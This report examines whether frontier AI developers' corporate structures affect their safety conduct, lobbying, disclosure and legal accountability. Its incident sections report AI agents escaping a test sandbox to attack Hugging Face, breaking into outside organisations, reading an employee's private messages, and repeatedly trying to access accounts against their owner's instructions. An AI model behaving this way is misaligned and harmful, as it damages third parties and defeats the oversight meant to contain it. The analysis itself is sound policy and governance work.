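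Critics of Anthropic argue that it wants rules that burden its rivals. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Musk's motives are open to the same suspicion, since he was suing OpenAI when he endorsed SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of public spirit, because it already published a framework and would spend little on complying. But Google and OpenAI could have complied just as cheaply and did not endorse the bill. SB 53 also exempts small developers from its heavier duties, which is evidence against the view that it was meant to keep new competitors out.

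Anthropic supported SB 1047 after obtaining changes that reduced the burden the bill would have placed on it. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop the state's power to punish careless developers before any disaster had happened, and he largely agreed. This is the clearest case of a developer altering the text of a frontier AI bill. The change weakened the bill but may also have made it easier to pass, so people who trust Anthropic and people who distrust it can both cite the episode.

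More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter in September 2024 urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employers had lobbied against it. Employees' opinions evidently differed less from company to company than the official positions did.

### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million, much as in earlier years. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports these figures from the Financial Times. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which brings Anthropic's nine-month total to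 about $5.6 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Mission-bound companies were spending less on lobbying than the big listed groups but raising their budgets faster. One would expect this of young companies building a presence in Washington, whatever their corporate form. Infobae warns that companies may use either of two accounting methods, so small differences in reported spending mean little.

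Neither the spending totals nor the topics that lobbyists must report show whether a company wanted stricter or weaker rules. Anthropic listed the AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026)). POGO, a watchdog group, acknowledges in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that some companies favour more oversight, but quotes an advocate who says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

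Companies also lobby through trade associations, whose spending does not appear in the companies' own totals. One of their main aims was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That margin suggests that lobbying budgets do not determine the rules.

### Election money

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

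Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among its other large donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

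| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals and results are from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit published soon after the vote. Stan cites a tracker that puts AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats at only $79 million, so the networks' own totals probably include other costs.

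Leading the Future's 85% success rate, against 59% for Public First, is weak evidence of its influence because it mostly chose safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In a riskier race, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

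Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. The campaign against him may have discouraged other legislators from pursuing AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, won House seats with help from Public First.

Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which helps whoever wants to block a bill. The Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive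 the FRONTIER Act, but a Democratic landslide and public anger over data centres explain the proposal better than Public First's $63 million does.

The Brockmans gave this money as private donors, so the foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors had no say in it. While OpenAI was welcoming the RAISE Act, its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a committee that set out to defeat Alex Bores, one of the act's authors. Employees did more than the foundation to restrain Brockman. NDTV Profit reports that their protests after the Bores race led him to drop a second gift of $25 million. Staff had also forced OpenAI's board to reinstate the chief executive in 2023.

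The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million of company money on state elections, at a time when state legislators were writing most of the American rules on AI. Zuckerberg could approve such a plan without worrying about a shareholder revolt. Musk personally spent the most, more than $445 million on the election as a whole, but mostly on causes other than AI, so his company's policy on frontier safety is a small part of his political influence.

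### Frameworks and reports before any duty

Before 2025 no law required a developer to publish a safety framework. The companies published theirs in the same order as they appear in the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

| Developer | First safety framework | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No deadline |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No deadline |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before an AI summit in Seoul |
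| Meta | February 2025 | Just before the deadline agreed at Seoul |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | Missed its own target of May |

The order in which companies published safety frameworks is better evidence for corporate form than the lobbying record, because the two mission-bound companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published first, before anyone had asked them to. Leaders' beliefs could still explain the order, since Google DeepMind, which has no mission-bound form, published only five months after OpenAI. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised the British and Korean governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Meta and xAI published nothing until that promise fell due, so a non-binding promise to governments led them to publish when their internal structures had not.

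A safety report on a specific model, often called a system card or model card, is more informative than a framework, since it describes the tests that the developer ran and what they found. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would publish such reports for significant new models. Their compliance varied, even within the same company:

- Anthropic released a 120-page system card on the day it launched Claude 4, in May 2025.
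- OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after the model's release. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without any report, on the ground that the model was not at the frontier.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul.
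- Meta's card for Llama 4, from April 2025, covered catastrophic risks only briefly.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. It had never made the White House promise.

OpenAI kept the same nonprofit parent from 2023 to early 2025 and became less punctual, probably because it was releasing more models against closer competitors. Google's delay looks similar. Anthropic was the most reliable of the five, but it also released fewer models and sold heavily to businesses, which want documentation.

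### After the duties began

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. On 20 August xAI published its full safety framework and a model card for Grok 4, three weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. Public criticism in July, some of it from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, may have influenced xAI as much as the law did, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Even so, the company that had resisted disclosure longest changed its practice within weeks of the duties taking effect, while its owner and corporate form stayed the same. This is consistent with the view that law makes corporate form secondary.

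The Code makes less information public than this example suggests. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office but must publish summaries only where that helps to reduce systemic risk, so a developer can satisfy the regulator while outsiders learn very little.

SB 53's publication requirement, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prompted developers to publish new documents beforehand. xAI dated a revised framework 31 December 2025. Anthropic published a compliance framework that month and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This arrangement lets a company promise more than the law requires without making every promise enforceable, but it also lets the company withdraw the extra promises with little legal risk.

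The act also gave outsiders a legal basis for complaining about broken promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. Before 2026 the complaint would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 it is a matter for the attorney general, who would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote.

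## How differently structured companies behaved in the 2026 incidents

The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards OpenAI had promised, not damage done by a model. Five months later, agents OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and by the end of the year all five leading American developers had incidents of some kind to explain. These companies have very different owners and boards, so the incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of whether corporate form makes a developer more careful.

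### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that uses a browser or other software to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers test how well an agent can hack by letting it attack dummy targets inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no route to anyone else's computers.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

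OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were loose. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its system was responsible.

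California alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

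On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Four nonprofits suing the developers list two more in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026): a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia's vote-count data without paying for it.

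There is less evidence about the other three companies. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its systems hacked into places they should not have. Reuters saw more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff described unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. One employee realised that Muse had been reading private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, when it reminded them to answer one. A Meta spokesman called these "isolated incidents".

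The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* summarises that Reuters report and adds two cases. In the first, someone used Google's Gemini agents in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit, but the article does not make clear who was running them. In the second, two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into staff accounts at NewCore, a security company, and failed each time. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

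| Company and form | Incident and date | Who noticed | How the public learned | Outside investigation | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, PBC under a nonprofit parent | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit; California | Tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments, a policy on disclosing incidents, training pauses |
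| OpenAI | Data from Australian government websites, June | Unclear | Press reports on 23 September | California | As above |
| Anthropic, PBC with a mission trust | Break-ins at three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Its own disclosure on 30 July | Unclear | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| Meta, founder-controlled | Muse read an employee's private messages, date unclear | An employee | Reuters, from internal posts | Unclear | Unclear |
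| Google, listed group | Attempt to hack a nonprofit, date unclear | Unclear | Press reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, founder-controlled | 31 attempts on staff accounts, date unclear | NewCore, the target | NewCore's blog post | NewCore itself | Unclear |

### Whether the differences follow corporate form

The worst known incidents happened at the two PBCs, so a mission-bound structure is not enough to prevent such failures. But this does not show that PBCs are less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models and run many hacking tests, so they have more chances to fail. They may also look harder for failures. French nuclear stations under closer monitoring reported more faithfully without being any less safe, and something similar could be true of AI developers. Eighty losses of control in 10,000 tests would be a far worse record than 80 in a million, so nobody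 can compare companies without knowing how many tests each one ran.

Corporate form also has little to do with how quickly the public learned of the incidents. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended, but about three months passed between the Australian incident and the first press reports. OpenAI had the same nonprofit parent in both cases. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had noticed the July attack and disclosed it publicly. Anthropic also took more than three months to disclose its earliest break-in, and OpenAI's announcement probably prompted it to review its records. Still, to its credit, Anthropic seems to have published its account before a victim or a newspaper did.

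The companies' disclosures are weak evidence that corporate form mattered, because the pattern depends on how Meta is classified. The two PBCs arguably published their own accounts, while Meta and xAI left that to Reuters and NewCore. If only the PBCs disclosed, the probability of chance alone picking out those two from the five companies is 1 in 10, as with the safety ratings. If Meta's admission to having hacked into places also counts as disclosure, three companies disclosed, and the probability that both PBCs would be among them by chance is 3 in 10.

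The mission-bound bodies seem to have played little part in these events. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI's replies to the lawsuits, as NPR and the Associated Press quote them, do not mention the committee.

OpenAI's failures were more ordinary. According to NPR, the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, and California alleges that it discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Similarly, in the Australian mines that shared a board but had very different accident records, people near the work knew something that their managers either did not hear or did not act on. A trust or foundation is far removed from those workers and managers.

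The attack changed what OpenAI asked of legislators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August the company asked the state to strengthen its frontier AI law, which it had declined to endorse a year earlier. OpenAI's corporate form did not change between July and August, so a public embarrassment apparently moved its policy further than its nonprofit parent had.

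### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that also demanded answers from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

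Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, four months after the attack. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes this as the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. He makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents into other people's systems.
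- OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, because the danger to everyone with a connected computer outweighs whatever value unsafe testing has.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants each defendant to pay a $2,500 penalty per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations when a company has misled the public. In 2020 a California judge found about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and fined it $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

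A large part of the case concerns what happened after the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI held back "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this is true, OpenAI's disclosures look less impressive than the table suggests. OpenAI had published a policy in September promising to err on the side of transparency, but such a policy lets the company choose what counts as an incident.

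Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists what the company has done since July, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He has a point, since Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, had admitted to breaking into three organisations, and no state had sued it over those break-ins when Bonta sued OpenAI. But the attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and the claims about misleading statements and obstruction concern OpenAI alone. No court has decided whether they are true.

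One visible effect of OpenAI's corporate form is that Bonta named the foundation as well as the company. The foundation, whose purpose is to keep OpenAI to its mission, is now a defendant in a case about whether OpenAI endangered the public. However, both claims rest on law that applies to any business, and Bonta could have brought them against Meta or Google. He has additional powers over OpenAI because its parent is a charity, but this suit does not rely on them.

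### The other suits and inquiries

| Who sued | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June, with a motion on 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Harm to children, false claims of safety, later the cyberattacks |
| Eight states, separately | 14 October | OpenAI | Consumer protection | ChatGPT's design and its effect on vulnerable users |
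| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | Unfair competition | Development of more capable models |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Cyberattacks and unsafe testing |
| Oregon and Virginia, separately | 23 November | SpaceX, X Corp. and other Musk companies | Consumer protection | Sexual images made with Grok |

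Florida went furthest towards stopping a developer. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and to require it to keep ChatGPT from minors. Altman had just told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models they cannot keep under control, so Uthmeier wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports.

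He also argues that because Florida's statute expressly allows injunctions, the state has to show only that it is likely to win, while a private plaintiff would also have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm (WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed his motion for a court-ordered pause. Pusateri said the company wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". A dispute over whether the case belonged in state or federal court had delayed it until a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so OpenAI's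 pause took effect before the court had decided whether to order one.

The eight states that sued on 14 October accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They also want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That is a striking request in a consumer case, and a judge may well ask how it relates to the harm to users. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

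Only the nonprofits' suit treats every kind of company alike. The nonprofits ask for one order against all five developers, forbidding any system more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). If a court granted and enforced that order, a founder and a trustee would have the same choices about new models, as the theory of the strict minimum predicts.

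The plaintiffs will find it hard to get that far. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a judge might still hesitate to freeze an entire industry on that basis.

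Federal officials have done less in public. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September.

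In Europe, the Commission's first tool is a formal request for information. Its enforcement powers over developers took effect on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. Under the Act, it can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers alone, which would be useful against the kind of response Bonta describes.

### Whether anyone has used a frontier AI law

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but neither of the San Francisco suits is, on its face, brought under it. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the nonprofits cite only the Unfair Competition Law. The suits in the other states rest on consumer law, and those states had no frontier AI statute in force.

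Bonta probably relied on general law rather than SB 53 partly because most break-ins fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident. He may also have preferred the remedies, since SB 53 provides for fines and he wants a court to supervise how OpenAI tests its models. The choice gives up larger potential fines. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $80 million, compared with $400,000 under the simplest count of his present claim.

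SB 53 may still matter indirectly, because a plaintiff can prove a violation of the Unfair Competition Law by showing that a business practice broke another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids similar conduct involving safety frameworks and statements about catastrophic risk.

The nonprofits cannot enforce SB 53, so they argue that the developers have violated California's public policy of promoting safe frontier AI. Courts have sometimes held a practice unfair because it offends a policy set out in a statute. The nonprofits also rely on a separate California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

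These cases complicate the view that law makes corporate form secondary. General law applies to every company whatever its structure, but plaintiffs invoked it months after the incidents and disagreed about what to ask for. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to disclose and which tests to stop.

### Grok and sexual images

No company wanted the agents to escape. In the Grok case, if the states are right, the product worked as its makers intended. Here the developers did behave differently from one another.

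xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave all Grok users tools to create and edit images in December 2025. By January people were using them to make realistic sexual images of others without consent, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's argument that most major developers had designed their products to prevent this, while Musk's companies removed the usual safeguards to win users for a lagging product. The Safety account on X called such images "abhorrent", blamed users who broke its terms, and said that the company had tightened Grok's protections during the year.

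Founder control fits this case fairly well, but it seems to have made Musk's choice easy without making it likely. Nobody at the company could overrule him if he wanted a looser product. Zuckerberg has the same kind of power at Meta, yet Virginia does not accuse Meta of removing these safeguards. OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, had planned an erotica feature for ChatGPT, though a feature for adults is very different from sexual images of real people who never agreed to them.

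Governments that acted directly got a quicker response than the American states. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans soon after the images spread, other countries opened or widened investigations, and the company then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. In the United States, 35 attorneys general asked the company in January to block the material, and Oregon and Virginia sued in November, about eleven months after the launch. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, argues that the company deliberately made its changes ineffective to avoid discouraging people from using Grok.

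## Which corporate forms regulators find easier to oversee

State officials pressed Elon Musk's companies about Grok for most of 2026, and California spent the autumn trying to get documents from OpenAI. Musk's companies have a controlling founder and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, so neither form guarantees that a company will cooperate. But the officials had different legal tools in the two cases, partly because of corporate form.

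A company is easier to oversee if a regulator can do four things:

- get accurate information from it;
- find a person who must answer for its decisions;
- order a change and see it happen;
- count on someone inside to object, or to report it, when managers go wrong.

A company could do well on all four tests and still build a dangerous model, but a regulator who can do none of the things they test for will probably learn of the danger only after people have been harmed.

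### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

An attorney general who wants to sue Meta has to show that it broke a law, such as one on consumer protection or privacy. For a charity, showing that the directors neglected its purpose can be enough. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

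Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring, whereas xAI could drop its benefit status without anyone's approval. In September 2025, before they had agreed to anything, they reminded OpenAI's board that its plan was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq. News reports had by then linked chatbots to suicides. Jennings took just over a year to complete her review, with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank.

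The conditions that both states obtained in October 2025 include the foundation's control of the commercial board and its safety committee's power to halt a release. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI adds several terms that bear on oversight:

- Senior staff of the commercial company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees twice a year.
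- The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors or a move out of California. The state can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

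These terms have gaps. The 21 days give Bonta time to go to court but no veto. The foundation controls the company only while it keeps a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. Most members of that board also sit on the company's board. They must take yearly training on their duties to each organization, but the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

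The agreement does not oblige the foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the agreement's first year, claims that it does. The agreement does entitle the foundation to use the company's staff and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides.

The agreement has had at least one visible effect. It required a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that requirement before the deadline. The *Report Card* points out that there are still only two such directors out of 11. The committee's power to halt a release has had no clear publicly visible effect. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer at the time of the deal that the nonprofit's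 control was "illusory" because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business.

California's right to meetings did not get it the information it wanted about the Hugging Face attack, so Bonta had to serve a subpoena. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information, but Bonta has since complained that its answers fell far short.

Better meetings with state officials might not have helped much. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Executives who met state officials in June could therefore have been completely honest without mentioning the traffic.

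Neither state seems to have gone to court over the agreement itself. Bonta's suit relies on general law, and the memorandum leaves both sides free to bring other cases. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department has served its own subpoena on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes her warning, made after the restructuring, that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

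In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). His promise in the memorandum not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so he could still object if it left any out. But undoing the restructuring would be very hard now that investors have relied on it. Both officials probably had the most influence while OpenAI needed their consent.

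OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission-bound structures, but only OpenAI's has a public official with standing to defend the mission. In 2023, Anthropic described its trust as a "purpose trust" that the company and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders could enforce. The trust is not a charity under an attorney general's supervision.

### What PBC status adds

PBC status gives a regulator very little by itself, because only stockholders can enforce the directors' balancing duty. The company must send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but unless its charter or bylaws require more, it need not publish the statement or measure itself against an outside standard. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a yearly public report, which goes well beyond what the PBC statute requires.

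Few if any suits over the balancing duty have reached judgment since Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, partly because plaintiffs need a large stake. In an unlisted PBC they must hold 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's listing price would have been worth about $22 billion. Listing cut the requirement to $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares, so thousands of investors may now qualify.

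Stockholders have little reason to sue to make Anthropic more careful, since they would be paying lawyers to reduce the company's profits and probably the value of their own shares. A stockholder who thinks the company is too cautious has a better financial motive to sue. Either suit would also have to overcome the courts' deference to directors.

Shareholders of an ordinary corporation have even less legal power to make directors consider harm outside the company. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, sued Meta's directors, arguing that they should consider the damage the company did to the wider economy, and so to his other investments. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company.

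### Listing and Anthropic's prospectus

Outsiders probably learned more about Anthropic's risks from its listing than they ever had from its PBC status. Its prospectus devotes about 94 pages to risk factors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. One is an incident so destructive that no insurer would cover the damages. Another is that models may act in "misaligned, or autonomous ways", and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company gives the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. By the time the prospectus was public, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had been able to question Anthropic about its plans for months, because the company had submitted a draft confidentially.

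Securities law also makes particular people answerable. If a prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, without proving intent to deceive. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defence. In theory, Anthropic could owe its buyers up to the $93.5 billion they paid, if the falsehood made the shares worthless. After a listing, the chief executive and finance chief must certify every quarterly and annual report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

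A case against Alphabet shows how securities law can reach a company's decisions about public safety, or at least about privacy. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and decided not to tell the public. Alphabet's next reports to investors described such problems as something that might happen. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. Alphabet settled in 2024, about six years after the decision to stay silent, for $350 million, a tiny sum for a company its size.

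Securities law protects investors, though, and they don't need to know everything that a safety regulator would. If an Anthropic agent did $10 million of damage to another company, the loss would be about 0.001% of Anthropic's market value, so Anthropic could argue that it didn't matter to investors. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that rule covers attacks on their own systems and probably wouldn't cover a break-in by their model at another company.

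Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, expects a stock market listing to produce much more information, because investors will ask questions and Anthropic will want their trust. He told the Associated Press, in a story on Boston 25 News, that this incentive could be as powerful as the company's other governance mechanisms. The blogger thezvi finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as routine and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. They can both be right, because long lists of warnings are useful to outsiders even though companies write them mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company seeking investors also has reason to sound ordinary.

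All of these disclosure duties still apply to Anthropic even though it is a controlled company. The exemption for controlled companies concerns the membership of some committees, and the audit committee must still be independent. The exemption therefore weakens Anthropic on the fourth test, because a nominating committee without insiders would be more likely to choose directors who object.

### Founders and conglomerates

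A founder who holds most of the votes easily passes the second and third tests, because it is clear who is responsible and he can order a change immediately. But if he opposes the change, the directors cannot force him to make it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to deal with this problem at Facebook, now Meta. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over its handling of users' data and to create a board committee on privacy. Mark Zuckerberg could not choose the committee's members, and he could not dismiss them alone. He also had to certify every quarter that the company was following its privacy programme, and faced personal penalties if he certified falsely. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did not hold Zuckerberg liable for what had already happened.

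The FTC's order against Meta shows that a regulator can impose an internal check on a founder-controlled company without changing the founder's shareholding. It is less clear whether the check worked. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully, citing gaps that the independent assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation.

Musk is a less encouraging example. In 2018 he and Tesla settled with the SEC over his tweet claiming he had the funding to take Tesla private. He gave up the chairmanship for three years, and Tesla agreed to review his posts about the company. Five months later the SEC went back to court, accusing him of posting without review. He owned only about a fifth of Tesla then and has far more control over SpaceX now.

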